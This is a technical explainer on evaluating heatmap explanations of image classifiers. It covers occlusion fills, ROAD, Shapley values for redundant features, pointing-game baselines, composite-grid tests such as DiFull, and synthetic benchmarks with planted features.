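The left side limits how accurate a retrained network can be. The first term on the right is the information in the remaining pixels, which is what the test should measure. The second is the information in the outline. The third term can cancel the second only if the outline is hard to make out in the filled image. A plain grey fill leaves the outline fully visible, so the third term is zero and all the information leaked by the outline is included in the total.

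Their solution is a fill that hides the hole, which they call noisy linear imputation:

1. Treat each missing pixel as an unknown and set it equal to a weighted average of its eight neighbours. The four direct neighbours get a weight of 1/6 each and the four diagonal ones 1/12 each, so that the weights add up to 1.
2. Insert the values of all neighbours that are still there.
3. Solve the equations together, since neighbouring missing pixels depend on each other.
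4. Add a little random noise, so that a network can't recognise filled pixels by their being exact averages.

Suppose two missing pixels, $a$ and $b$, lie side by side. If the known neighbours contribute 80 to the first and 45 to the second, the equations are

$$a = 80 + \tfrac{b}{6}, \qquad b = 45 + \tfrac{a}{6}$$

and the solution is $a = 90$, $b = 60$. A large hole gives thousands of such equations, but each involves at most nine pixels, so a computer solves them quickly.

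To check the fill, Rong and colleagues trained a small network to tell filled pixels from original ones. The network made almost no mistakes when the fill was a fixed colour, but many more with the new fill. With the new fill, the ranking of methods was also much the same with and without retraining, so they dropped the retraining and called the resulting test ROAD (RemOve And Debias). Testing one method took 33 seconds with ROAD, compared with 65 minutes with ROAR.

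Blurry heatmaps still have an advantage under ROAD. When Song and colleagues repeated their experiment with it, the Gaussian blur improved the result in 78 of 81 comparisons and the other filter in 76. ROAD hides the edges of a removed region but doesn't restore its content, and removing one compact region still destroys more content than removing scattered ones.

### Does another fill give another ranking?

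An evaluator can fill the covered region with grey, a piece of another photograph or the output of an image generator. In *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024) compared three explanation methods and showed that their ranking can change with the fill. When they removed the most important regions first and filled them with pieces of random training images, Integrated Gradients ranked first and plain gradients last. When they instead used a diffusion model, which generates a plausible continuation of the surroundings, LRP ranked first and Integrated Gradients last. When they removed the least important regions first, Integrated Gradients ranked last with the training images and first with the diffusion model.

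They repeated the comparison in 40 set-ups, combining five fills, four region sizes and two versions of the same network. Removing the most important regions first gave 17 different rankings of the methods, and removing the least important first gave 23. Someone promoting a particular method could therefore probably find a set-up in which it ranks first.

To judge the fills themselves, Blücher and colleagues cover regions in random order and record the probability of the original class at each step. The average over many orders is the R-OMS score ("reference-out-of-model-scope"):

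$$\text{R-OMS} = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\frac{1}{n}\sum_{s=0}^{n} f\big(x_{\pi,s}\big)\right]$$

Here $\pi$ is a random order of the $n$ regions, and $x_{\pi,s}$ is the image with only the first $s$ regions in that order visible. A high score means the network still recognises the image from the visible regions, so the fill itself does little damage.

The diffusion model's fills scored highest. Pieces of training images scored low even though they are natural, apparently because they don't match the rest of the picture. The score of a grey fill depended on the network. One version of ResNet50 performed poorly on images with grey patches, while another still recognised heavily covered images because it had learned in training to ignore uniform areas. So one can't tell by eye whether a fill is suitable.

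The R-OMS score also explains why the two orders of removal disagree. When the most important regions are removed first, a good heatmap makes the curve fall faster than random removal does. The area under its curve can be smaller than the area under the random curve by at most the R-OMS score, because the area can't go below zero. When the least important regions are removed first, a good heatmap makes the curve fall more slowly, and the area can be larger by at most one minus that score. A fill that makes the output drop quickly under random removal therefore leaves little room for heatmaps to differ in the first test, and one that makes it drop slowly leaves little room in the second.

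Blücher and colleagues combine the two removal orders by subtracting the area for most important first from the area for least important first. Suppose that with some fill the area is 0.25 when the most important regions are removed first, 0.70 when the least important go first and 0.40 when the order is random. The heatmap does better than the random order by 0.15 in the first case and 0.30 in the second, or 0.45 in total. This total equals 0.70 − 0.25, so it doesn't depend on the 0.40. If insertion and deletion use the same fill, the combined score is the insertion score minus the deletion score. With the combined score, the 40 set-ups gave only 7 rankings, and these differed only in the order of neighbouring or low-ranked methods.

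Consistent rankings could still be wrong, for example if both removal orders give blurry heatmaps better scores. But the combined ranking also agrees with the one from removing the most important regions first and using the most reliable fills. One would expect that test to work best with those fills.

Even the "best" fill may not suit the explanation. Cai and colleagues point out that many methods define importance relative to a particular reference. If a heatmap describes the difference between the photograph and a black image, a test that replaces a boat with painted water measures something else. A generator filling a boat-shaped hole in a lake might also paint another boat, and then the score would hardly fall. Reports should therefore always describe the fill used.

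### Two wheels, either of which is enough

So far the worry has been that the output falls for the wrong reason. It can also fail to fall when it should. Suppose a network gives "car" a score of 1 if it can see at least one wheel, and 0 otherwise. A photograph shows two wheels:

| Left wheel | Right wheel | Car score |
|---|---|---|
| visible | visible | 1 |
| covered | visible | 1 |
| visible | covered | 1 |
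| covered | covered | 0 |

Covering either wheel changes nothing, so a small sliding square gives a heatmap with zeros everywhere. Yet the network looks at nothing but wheels.

Retraining can hide a feature's importance even when covering the feature would reveal it. If another network used only the left wheel, covering that wheel would show this. But if one removes the left wheel from every photograph and retrains, the new network can switch to the right wheel without losing accuracy. Hooker and colleagues note that ROAR may show no decline until a whole set of interchangeable features is gone. They remove pixels in several stages partly so that a late, sudden fall in accuracy will reveal such a set.

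The direct remedy is to cover several regions at once. With 25 regions there are 300 pairs, which is few enough to test, but a car might have a third clue, such as a number plate, that is also enough by itself, so covering two clues would still leave one. Checking every combination would take $2^{25}$, or about 34 million, forward passes.

Shapley values, an idea from game theory, combine all of these cases into one number per region. Imagine starting from a fully covered image and uncovering the regions one by one in random order. A region's Shapley value is the average rise in the output at the moment it appears:

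$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

$N$ is the set of all $n$ regions, and $v(S)$ is the output when only the regions in $S$ are visible. In half of all orders of revealing the regions, the left wheel appears before the right one and raises the score from 0 to 1. In the other half, it adds nothing because the right wheel has already raised the score to 1. Each wheel therefore gets ½, and the rest of the picture gets 0.

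In practice one samples some of the orders. With 25 regions, 100 random orders take about 2,400 forward passes, compared with 26 for covering each region once. The extra computation seems to help. On Blücher and colleagues' combined score, Shapley values reached 0.47, covering one region at a time reached 0.33, and LRP, which needs only one backward pass, reached 0.35. The Shapley values used the same fill as the test, which raises their score, but even the worst-matched fill tested gave 0.40.

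Shapley values have drawbacks besides cost. Many of the images have almost everything covered, so the off-distribution problem returns in a severe form. The credit also gets thinner as the number of substitutes grows: with ten interchangeable clues, each gets only a tenth. And one can't tell from the two values of ½ whether either wheel is enough or both are necessary. If the score were 1 only when both wheels were visible, each would get ½ as well. One further calculation separates the two cases:

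$$v(\text{both}) - v(\text{left}) - v(\text{right}) + v(\text{neither})$$

This is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1 if either wheel is enough, and 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = +1 if the network needs both.

### When the words can stand in for the picture

A vision-language model takes an image and a question, and it can sometimes guess the answer from the question alone. In *Measuring Cross-Modal Synergy*, Ky, Ghamizi and Cordy (2026) asked models questions like "Is there a tennis racket?" and used a human-drawn box around the object as the heatmap. For some images the deletion curve stayed nearly flat even though the box was correct, because the model could still guess the answer from the words, just as the car network could still use the other wheel.

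In the extreme case, the words alone are enough, and the score stays at 1 however much of the image is missing. Every heatmap, even a random one, then gets the worst possible deletion score and the best possible insertion score. Ky and colleagues also found that explanation methods ranked in a completely different order when they removed parts of the image than when they removed words.

Their remedy is to remove from both. Let $I_{-k}$ be the image without the share $k$ of its patches that the explanation ranks highest, and $T_{-k}$ the text without its highest-ranked words. At each step they compute

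$$\mathrm{syn}(k) = f(I_{-k}, T_{-k}) - f(I_{-k}, T) - f(I, T_{-k}) + f(I, T)$$

They do the same while restoring patches and words to an empty input, and average the areas under the two curves. With ten steps, this takes 62 forward passes, or about 11 seconds for one image and question. A more exact calculation based on Shapley values took 281 seconds, and the results of the two methods agreed closely on 200 examples.

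Ky and colleagues compared eight methods on three models and three sets of questions. The best scored about 0.10, and random explanations scored 0.07. Methods that trace information through the model's attention layers did best. Two methods designed specifically for vision-language models scored only 0.08, and the researchers suspect these mostly highlight conspicuous objects.

However, the formula still fails in the case that prompted it. It is the same calculation as in the two-wheels example, with the image and the words in place of the wheels. If the model needs both, removing the right patches and words gives 0 − 0 − 0 + 1 = 1. If either is enough, it gives 0 − 1 − 1 + 1 = −1, so an explanation that finds the right patches and words early scores worse than one that finds them late. The score therefore rewards explanations for finding parts of the image and text that work together, which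 matches faithfulness only if the model has to combine them. Ky and colleagues used question sets that others had curated to make guessing from the text harder, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

### Editing the finding out of an X-ray

Instead of putting a patch over a region, one can change what it shows. In *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models*, Xiong, Jin and colleagues (2026) did this with chest X-rays on which experts had drawn boxes around findings such as an enlarged heart. They asked six vision-language models whether the finding was present, and kept an example only if it passed three checks:

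1. The model answers correctly.
2. An image editor repaints the inside of the box so that the finding disappears, and the model changes its answer.
3. The editor repaints everything outside the box, and the model keeps its answer.

The second check shows that the model needs the region. The third makes it unlikely that the model changes its answer whenever the image is edited, or that it bases its answer on another part of the image. Together they make the expert's box a much better standard than an unchecked one. But only 2.3% of the questions passed all three checks for one general-purpose model, and 4.9% for a version of it with medical training. Across all models and two ways of answering, 3,940 examples remain, and these are the ones in which the model happened to use the region the expert had marked.

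Xiong and colleagues compared 11 existing methods on these examples, and none reliably found the box. On one of the three image collections, the best method reached an average IoU of 39%, but it marked practically the whole X-ray. Sliding occlusion reached 22%.

The paper's own method, MedFocus, reached 54%. It finds 11 anatomical regions, such as the left lung or the outline of the heart, blacks out a box around each and measures how far the probability of the model's original answer falls. It also covers a few medically sensible combinations, such as both lungs together, which catches some cases of redundancy without trying every combination. Part of its lead probably comes from choosing among anatomical boxes, which resemble the experts' boxes more closely than arbitrary shapes do.

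Xiong and colleagues also tried MedFocus with the image editor's more realistic replacements instead of black boxes, and the average IoU over all three collections fell from 38% to 32%. This is surprising, since the same editor had helped to select the examples. Perhaps the edits sometimes left traces of the finding that a black box would have hidden. To rule out that the black box itself caused the drop in the original answer's probability, they also covered a region of the same size elsewhere, and the probability fell far less.

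### What one can conclude from a drop, or from none

A drop means that the output for this image depends on what is in the region, given this fill and with everything else visible. To conclude that the network was using the original content, one also has to rule out that the patch itself caused the drop. In the boat photograph, the sky serves as a control. Covering the water lowered the score from 6 to 3, but covering the sky left it at 6. If a patch alone were enough to lower the score, the one over the sky should have lowered it too. Patches of equal size and a second fill would make the control stronger, since a grey patch might look like a cloud in the sky but not on the water.

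The size of a drop is harder to interpret. The water's drop of 3 and the hull's drop of 2 can't be added up or read as shares of the score, because each depends on the other region being visible. A drop after retraining means that the altered images have lost information a new network could use, whether or not the original network used it.

If covering a region doesn't lower the score, the region was not necessary while everything else was visible. The sky may be irrelevant, or it may be a substitute for something else in the image. Covering both the sky and the water would help distinguish these cases. If the score stays at 3, the sky was not making up for the missing water. If it falls to 1, the sky mattered, which covering it alone could not show.

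## Does pointing at the object show what the network used?

In the lake photograph, the boat score depends most on the water, so a faithful heatmap peaks there and the pointing game counts a miss. Another heatmap might peak on the hull just because the method highlights whatever stands out in a picture. That heatmap counts as a hit, although it has little to do with how the network computed the score.

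The pointing game avoids this objection if it is used only to measure plausibility, meaning how well heatmaps agree with human annotations. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) uses it this way and reports deletion scores alongside it. Other papers treat good localisation as a sign of faithfulness, as the CHiQPM paper does with its bird classifiers. That inference depends on whether the network's evidence lies on the object.

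### Evidence outside the outline

When the heatmap for "sink" peaked on the faucet, Zhang and colleagues attributed the miss to the network's attention. The pointing game can't show that the network used the faucet, because a poor explanation method could have produced the same miss. Covering the faucet and then the sink would help show whether it did.

*SVD-Fusion CAM* describes a medical case that is harder to settle. Its classifier sorts brain scans into three tumour types and healthy tissue with 97.9% accuracy. It recognises gliomas and meningiomas equally well, and they take up similar shares of the image (3.9% and 4.7%). Yet the paper's heatmaps peaked inside the tumour in 75.1% of meningioma scans and only 23.6% of glioma scans.

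The paper suggests that the scores differ because the evidence for each tumour is in a different place. A meningioma has sharp edges, so the features that identify it are mostly inside the outline. A glioma grows into the surrounding tissue, causes swelling and pushes other structures aside, and the classifier may rely on these signs. If so, the heatmaps for gliomas could be faithful and still score badly. This is plausible but untested. One could test it by covering the tumour in one copy of each scan and an equal area of the surrounding tissue in another, then seeing which lowers the classifier's glioma score more. Gliomas also have blurred edges, so the annotators' outlines may be less exact, which could also make the heatmaps score worse.

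The same experiments include a likely example of the opposite error. Of the eight existing methods compared, Layer-CAM had the best pointing game score on the brain scans, at 30.7%. But its heatmaps changed little when the researchers randomised the classifier's weights, so its hits are weak evidence about what the trained classifier used. Many tumours may be conspicuous enough to stand out in the feature maps however the classifier uses them.

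### How often does a random point hit?

If a box covers 60% of a picture, a random point lands inside it 60% of the time. Over a whole collection, the random hit rate is the average share of each picture that its boxes cover. A pointing game score means little unless it is compared with this base rate.

Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explainability Transfer?*, tested 13 explanation methods on ResNet-50 and seven vision transformers of various designs, including hybrids with convolutional layers. They used the same 1,000 photographs from ImageNet-S, a version of ImageNet with exact object outlines, and explained whichever class the network predicted. Two of the methods work only on the original type of transformer, which leaves 90 combinations of method and network.

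For the pointing game, Nishankar and colleagues drew the tightest box around each outline. These boxes covered 59% of the picture on average, and random points hit them 61% of the time. Six combinations scored below 61%. The table lists the random baseline and three of the best results, followed by these six. It also includes the energy-based score, which the researchers computed with the exact outlines.

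| Method and network | Peak inside the box | Share of heat inside the outline |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM, MaxViT-S | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Grad-CAM, Swin-B | 1.00 | 0.51 |
| VarGrad, ResNet-50 | 0.98 | 0.58 |
| Random baseline | 0.61 | 0.18 |
| Gradient, MaxViT-S | 0.58 | 0.28 |
| Grad-CAM++, EfficientViT-B2 | 0.56 | 0.30 |
| Input × gradient, MaxViT-S | 0.56 | 0.29 |
| Grad-CAM, EfficientViT-B2 | 0.55 | 0.27 |
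| Grad-CAM++, ViT-B/16 | 0.49 | 0.44 |
| Grad-CAM++, EfficientViT-B1 | 0.44 | 0.28 |

(VarGrad measures how much the gradient varies across noisy copies of the image. Input × gradient multiplies each pixel's gradient by its value.)

Another eight combinations scored between 0.62 and 0.64. With 1,000 photographs, the standard error of a rate near 0.61 is about 0.015, so these scores are hard to distinguish from random pointing, though 0.64 would look like a modest success to a reader who didn't know the base rate.

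The boxes also make high-scoring methods hard to tell apart. On ResNet-50, eight of the eleven applicable methods scored at least 0.92, because almost any compact heatmap near the middle of the picture peaks inside a large central box. Nishankar and colleagues therefore rely on the energy-based score. Its random baseline is 0.18, and none of the six methods they scored this way exceeded 0.60 on any network. Grad-CAM's perfect scores fell to between 0.51 and 0.60, and VarGrad matched or beat Grad-CAM on five of the eight networks.

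This comparison switches both from the peak to all of the heat and from boxes to outlines. The outlines alone probably explain much of the difference. *Playing the network backward* also used ImageNet-S, but scored the peak against the outlines. Plain gradients on ViT-B/16 hit 36% of the time there, compared with 65% in the benchmark with boxes. The two papers used different selections of photographs, so the comparison is rough.

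A heatmap can favor the object even when its peak does worse than a random point. All six combinations at the bottom of the table put more heat on the object than a flat heatmap would. The most striking is Grad-CAM++ on ViT-B/16, whose peak missed the box about half the time but which had 44% of its heat inside the outline, more than SmoothGrad had on the same network. A few isolated spikes in the background could produce this result. The benchmark also found that these heatmaps change a lot when the image changes very slightly.

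Grad-CAM's failure on EfficientViT is easier to explain. Grad-CAM assumes that each cell of the last feature maps describes the part of the picture beneath it. In EfficientViT, every cell contains information from the whole picture, and Nishankar and colleagues found that the responses varied much less from cell to cell than in Swin-B. So the heatmap's peak can land in a corner even if the network recognised the object by its shape.

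Rankings on one network correlated only weakly with rankings on another, with an average rank correlation of 0.35 between two networks and 0.17 between ResNet-50 and EfficientViT-B2. The networks also differ in size, from about 9 million to 88 million parameters, so it's unclear from the benchmark how much of the disagreement comes from their design.

The energy-based score fixes the high base rate and the crowding at the top, but not the problem of context. If 45% of the heat lies outside the outline, some of it may be noise and some may mark context, such as the water under a boat. Nishankar and colleagues also ran a test that compares heatmap values with the effect of altering pixels, but it could not separate the methods at all. They recommend more use of ground-truth localisation, although the outlines show only where the object is, not what the network used.

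### Other ways to allow for object size

The objects in Zhang and colleagues' difficult subset are small enough that a random point would seldom hit one. Pointing at the centre still works quite often on VOC07, because photographers put even small objects near the middle. A comparison therefore needs both a random baseline and a centre baseline. *READ* (Trędowicz, Kubaty and colleagues, 2026) includes both in its comparison of heatmaps for video classifiers.

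*SVD-Fusion CAM* divides the energy-based score by the share of the picture that the target covers, and calls the result lift. A flat heatmap has a lift of 1 whatever the size of the target. On VOC photographs, where the objects cover 44% of the picture on average, Grad-CAM had a median of 71.2% of its heat in the box. On the brain scans, where the tumours cover about 3%, the median was 3.4% in the outline. Despite this gap, the median lift was slightly higher on the scans (1.65) than on the photographs (1.53).

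Lift also has a limit, because a heatmap can have at most 100% of its heat on the target. The highest possible lift is about 2.3 (1/0.44) for an object that covers 44% of the picture, and about 33 (1/0.03) for one that covers 3%. A lift of 1.6 is therefore respectable for the large object but poor for the small one.

### Tied peaks

LIME and KernelSHAP (which estimates Shapley values) divide the image into patches of similar pixels, called superpixels, and give every pixel in a patch the same score, so their heatmaps have no single highest pixel. Quantus, a widely used software library for testing explanations, counts a hit if any of the pixels tied for the highest score lies on the object.

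Suppose the top superpixel has 1,000 pixels, of which 300 lie on the boat and 700 on the water. Under the Quantus rule this is a hit. Drawing one of the tied pixels at random would give a 30% chance of a hit. The Quantus rule even gives a perfect score to a completely flat heatmap, since all of its pixels are tied.

*Playing the network backward*, which treats the backward pass through a network as a game between two players, measured how much this matters. It scored the same heatmaps in three ways: with the Quantus rule, with one tied pixel drawn at random, and after averaging every heatmap over the same grid of cells, each 16 pixels square. These are some of the results for ViT-B/16 on 565 photographs:

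| Method | Typical number of tied pixels | Any tied pixel | One pixel drawn | Same grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP | 1,031 | 0.961 | 0.833 | 0.903 |
| LIME | 1,104 | 0.897 | 0.693 | 0.786 |
| TIBAV | 256 | 0.878 | 0.784 | 0.878 |
| LRP-γ | 1 | 0.873 | 0.873 | 0.968 |
| AttnLRP | 1 | 0.855 | 0.855 | 0.926 |
| SmoothGrad | 1 | 0.706 | 0.706 | 0.835 |

KernelSHAP leads under the Quantus rule, but LRP-γ, a variant of LRP that gives extra weight to positive connections, leads under the other two. LIME drops from second of these six methods to last. On ResNet-50, KernelSHAP also leads under the Quantus rule, at 0.965, but falls behind Grad-CAM under the other two.

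The common grid gives every method the same tolerance, because the winning cell always has 256 tied pixels. It also averages out noise, which is why SmoothGrad gains 13 points even though its heatmaps had no ties. Picking one of the tied pixels at random is a better way to correct for ties alone, because it doesn't change heatmaps without ties. The benchmark by Nishankar and colleagues also used Quantus, so its scores for LIME may be somewhat too high.

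### Objects smaller than a cell

A class activation map has one value per cell of a feature map, so it can't show where inside a cell the evidence lies. If an object covers a share $\rho$ of the image and the feature map has $H \times W$ cells, the object covers about

$$n = \rho H W$$

cells. In the brain scans, tumours of the pituitary gland cover 1.41% of the image on average. On an 8 × 8 feature map, that is 0.0141 × 64, or 0.9 cells.

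After enlargement, the heatmap's peak sits at the centre of a cell. A tumour less than one cell wide can lie between two centres, and then no heatmap from that layer can hit it. A tumour must be at least one cell wide in each direction to be sure of containing a centre. *SVD-Fusion CAM* sets the minimum at two cells in each direction, or about four cells in total, to allow for deep layers merging blocks of cells from the layer above.

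The pituitary results fit this reasoning. The classifier recognised these tumours almost perfectly, but the peaks of the paper's single-layer heatmaps hit only 7.3% of them. Adding a 30 × 30 feature map, on which the average tumour covers 12.7 cells, raised the hit rate to 27.7%. On VOC photographs, adding a finer layer raised the score by 21.4 points for objects covering less than 5% of the picture, but by only 1 point for those covering more than about a third. A miss on a small object may therefore come from the heatmap's coarse grid rather than from the evidence the network used.

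### Putting several photographs in one picture

Composite images avoid several of these problems. In the grid pointing game, which Böhle, Fritz and Schiele (2021) introduced in *Convolutional Dynamic Alignment Networks for Interpretable Classifications*, the picture is a grid of $n \times n$ photographs, each from a different class. The heatmap for a class should fall on that class's photograph. If $h_i$ is the total positive heat on photograph $i$, the score for that photograph's class is

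$$\mathrm{score}_i = \frac{h_i}{h_1 + h_2 + \dots + h_{n^2}}$$

This is the energy-based score with a whole photograph in place of the box. Suppose a 2 × 2 grid shows a terrier and a boat in the top row and a car and a spaniel in the bottom row. The positive heat for "terrier" adds up to

$$\begin{pmatrix} 50 & 6 \\ 4 & 40 \end{pmatrix}$$

in the four cells. The score is 50/100, or 0.5, while a flat heatmap would get 0.25.

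The base rate is always $1/n^2$, however large the objects are, and nobody has to draw bounding boxes. More importantly, heat on the context counts as correct. In the boat's cell, heat on the water scores the same as heat on the hull, so a faithful heatmap is no longer penalised when the network recognises boats by the water.

The network must be able to classify each photograph when it is shown alone. Otherwise, a heatmap can't be expected to pick out that photograph in a grid. Böhle and colleagues, who used 3 × 3 grids, therefore chose photographs with high scores for the correct class.

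*Focus! Rating XAI Methods and Finding Biases* (Arias-Duart, Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues, 2021) uses 2 × 2 mosaics in which two photographs show the target class and two show other classes. The Focus score is the share of positive heat on the two target photographs, so a flat heatmap scores 0.5. If the spaniel in the example were a second terrier and the heatmap stayed the same, the Focus score would be (50 + 40)/100, or 0.9.

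They prefer mosaics to removal tests because each quarter is an unaltered photograph at the size the network trained on, and only the borders between photographs are unusual. This is true of the small patterns, but the whole picture is still unusual, since few training photographs show a terrier above a car and beside a boat. The arrangement also had an effect in a test with cats and dogs, where Grad-CAM tended to score higher when the two target photographs were next to each other.

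In a comparison of six methods, LRP and Grad-CAM did consistently well, while SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients produced much the same heatmap regardless of the class being explained. *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (2024) extends the score to negative heat for methods that produce it.

Both composite tests rely on the assumption that the evidence for a class lies mainly in photographs of that class. Arias-Duart and colleagues acknowledge that this isn't always true, and use the exceptions to look for biases. If the heatmap for "cat" repeatedly highlights certain photographs of dogs, the network may be using something in them as evidence for "cat".

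### Cutting the connections between the photographs

*Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* (Rao, Böhle and Schiele, 2022) shows a grid with two breeds of dog in opposite corners. The network recognises each dog correctly in its own photograph, but in the grid the second dog also affects the score for the first breed, presumably because the two look alike. An occlusion heatmap correctly shows this effect, which lowers the heatmap's pointing-game score. In the terrier example, the 40 on the spaniel could be an error or a correct finding, and the grid pointing game doesn't show which.

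Their test, DiFull, removes the doubt by changing the network. Normally the convolutional layers process the whole grid, and the network then averages over all positions to get one score per class. DiFull works like this:

1. Pass each photograph through the convolutional layers separately.
2. Give each photograph its own copy of the classification layer, which averages only over that photograph's responses.
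3. Explain the class score that comes from one photograph, and measure the share of positive heat on it.

No pixel in the other photographs can now affect that score, so any heat on them is wrong, whatever they show. A milder version, DiPart, keeps the separate classification layers but lets the convolutional layers use pixels from across the borders. Its results were very similar.

Rao and colleagues used two convolutional networks, VGG11 and ResNet18, and photographs that the networks classified with at least 99% confidence. In each DiFull grid, the top left and bottom right photographs show the same class. If both show terriers and the heat is the same as before, the heatmap that scored 0.9 on Focus scores 0.5 on DiFull. The 40% of the heat on the second terrier is an error, because the network's score for the class came from the first terrier alone.

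Grad-CAM did well in the grid pointing game but worse on DiFull, where it made this error and highlighted both photographs of the repeated class. It did so because it averages the gradient over all positions before multiplying it by the feature map. Suppose a feature map responds to dog ears with a value of 8 in both terrier photographs. The gradient is 1 throughout the first photograph and 0 in the other three, so its average is 0.25, and both terriers get 0.25 × 8 = 2. Layer-CAM multiplies position by position, which would give 8 for the first terrier and 0 for the second, and it avoided the error.

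Gradient methods were almost perfect on DiFull because the gradient of a score is zero for every pixel that can't affect it, even in a network with random weights. Passing DiFull is therefore a minimum requirement, and a perfect score doesn't show whether the method finds the right evidence within the photograph. Sliding occlusion also did well, because covering pixels that can't affect the score doesn't change it. RISE did poorly in every setting because its random masks often cover parts of several photographs at once, so pixels that can't affect the score share the credit with pixels that do.

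In the ordinary grid pointing game, gradient methods did badly when applied to the whole network, down to the pixels. Their positive heat was nearly as likely to fall outside the right photograph as inside it. But Grad-CAM usually has a much easier task because it explains only the last step, from the final feature maps to the score. When Rao and colleagues applied the methods to the same final layer, Integrated Gradients and input × gradient did about as well as Grad-CAM.

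A wide Gaussian blur also closed the gap on VGG11, where Integrated Gradients at the pixel level overtook Grad-CAM at the final layer. The score counts only positive heat, so a car cell full of alternating values of +5 and −5 counts heavily against the heatmap although its total is zero. Blurring lets these values cancel. The same problem casts some doubt on the Focus result for Integrated Gradients, because Focus also sets negative values to zero. The heatmaps may have contained information about the class that the noise concealed. However, blurring improved Input × gradient on VGG11 but not on ResNet18, which Rao and colleagues attribute to a layer that rescales the responses and scrambles the signs of the contributions.

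*Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023) uses the same three settings. DiFull can prove that some of the highlighting in a heatmap is wrong, which the ordinary pointing game cannot do, but it tests a network nobody would use. In ResNet18, the last feature maps normally go straight into an average over all positions. As *SVD-Fusion CAM* points out, the gradient is then the same at every position, so Grad-CAM loses nothing by averaging it. DiFull's separate classification layers make the gradient differ between positions, which causes Grad-CAM to fail at that layer. This failure is a useful warning for networks whose score depends on where a feature appears, but it doesn't show that Grad-CAM's usual heatmaps for ResNet18 are wrong.

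Composite tests also can't judge where the heat falls within a photograph, as Rao and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose one cell holds a horse picture with a source tag, and the network recognises horses by the tag. A heatmap that marks the tag and one that marks the horse both get a perfect score. Counting the whole photograph as correct avoids penalising faithful heatmaps that mark the context, but it also rewards heatmaps that mark an object the network ignored.

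## Does a planted feature's mask show what the network used?

In the an8Flower images, the colour of the flower separates the classes by design, so an accurate network must get its information from the flower. We don't know which of the flower's pixels the network reads, because all the petals have the same colour and a few pixels would be enough.

Suppose the flower's mask has 400 pixels and a network reads the colour from just 40 of them. A heatmap that marks exactly those 40 may be exactly right, and it scores

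$$\text{precision} = \frac{40}{40} = 1, \qquad \mathrm{IoU} = \frac{40}{400} = 0.1$$

A heatmap that marks the whole flower gets an IoU of 1, although nine tenths of the pixels it marks had no effect on the output. The same heatmap would be correct for a different network that averages the colour over the whole flower. Both networks classify every image correctly, and the mask is the same for both. Using precision instead of the IoU doesn't solve this, because a heatmap that marks a single pixel anywhere on the flower also gets a precision of 1.

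A network can also use pixels outside the mask. If two images differ only in the flower, the difference between their outputs must come from the flower, but the rest of the picture may still affect both outputs. Suppose a camera records a petal's brightness as the petal's shade plus the strength of the light. Pale petals have a shade of 5 and dark ones a shade of 3, and the light varies from 0 to 4. A reading of 6 could be a pale petal in light of strength 1 or a dark one in light of strength 3. A good network tells them apart by subtracting the value of a background pixel that records only the light.

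Statisticians call such a variable a suppressor. The twelve numbers without a signal in Hooker and colleagues' artificial data were suppressors too. *XAI-TRIS* (2023), a benchmark of small images with planted shapes, gives the example of a background that captures the lighting. One version of the benchmark, also used in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025), smooths the background noise so that pixels around the shape share some of the noise on it. Both papers count heat on those pixels as a false positive. That is reasonable if a heatmap should show where the information about the class is, but not if it should show what the network used.

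Sometimes the designer has overlooked a second cue. Julius Adebayo and colleagues built pictures of dogs and birds in which the background always matched the label, and concluded that a correct heatmap should mark only the background. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, trained a network on these pictures and found that it was accurate with either the background or the animal alone, so a heatmap that marks the animal could be correct.

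Newer benchmark papers acknowledge the gap between a feature's mask and what the network used. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) places circles, squares and triangles on backgrounds from the *Where's Waldo?* books. It warns that the right explanation depends on the network, but assumes that the network's decision regions match the masks. *XAI-Units* (2025) argues that synthetic data give a trustworthy ground truth only when the evaluator also writes the model by hand, because many models can fit the same data equally well. Writing the model by hand removes the doubt about what it uses, but the result may have little in common with a trained image classifier. The following four benchmarks keep the trained network and narrow the gap in other ways.

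### Pasting dogs into bedrooms

Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, only need to know that a feature matters more to one network than to another, not how important it is to either.

They cut objects of ten classes out of COCO photographs and pasted them at random positions into photographs of ten kinds of scene. Every object appears in every scene, which gives 100,000 pictures, each with two labels, such as "dog" and "bedroom". One network learned the object labels and another the scene labels. To check that the networks differed as intended, Yang and Kim removed either the object or the scene from the test pictures:

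| Test pictures | Accuracy of object network | Accuracy of scene network |
|---|---|---|
| Object in a scene | 91.1% | 94.0% |
| Object on plain grey | 93.1% | 9.8% |
| Scene without the object | 9.7% | 95.5% |

With ten classes, guessing gives about 10%. The heatmap should therefore put more heat on the dog when it explains the object network. If $G(f)$ is the average heat on the object for network $f$, after scaling each heatmap to run from 0 to 1, the model contrast score is

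$$\mathrm{MCS} = G(f_{\text{object}}) - G(f_{\text{scene}})$$

A method that gives the dog 0.6 for the first network and 0.2 for the second scores 0.4. A method that gives it 0.9 and 0.8 scores only 0.1, because it highlights the dog for both networks.

TCAV, which rates the importance of a concept such as "dog" and draws no heatmap, scored best, with Grad-CAM a close second. The same two methods led in a finer test with ten scene networks. For the first network, a dog appeared in every bamboo forest and in no other kind of scene. For the second, it appeared in two kinds of scene, and so on up to all ten. Removing the dog lowered accuracy on bamboo forests by 14 to 21 points for the first six networks and by at most 2 points for the other four. Grad-CAM's heat on the dog followed this pattern closely, while guided backpropagation showed the dog's edges whether or not the dog mattered.

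Yang and Kim also compared explanations of the same scene with and without a pasted object. The scene network was slightly more accurate without the pasted objects, so an explanation should highlight a region less when it contains the object than when it shows the original scene. Grad-CAM and plain gradients met this condition most often, although gradients had a low contrast score.

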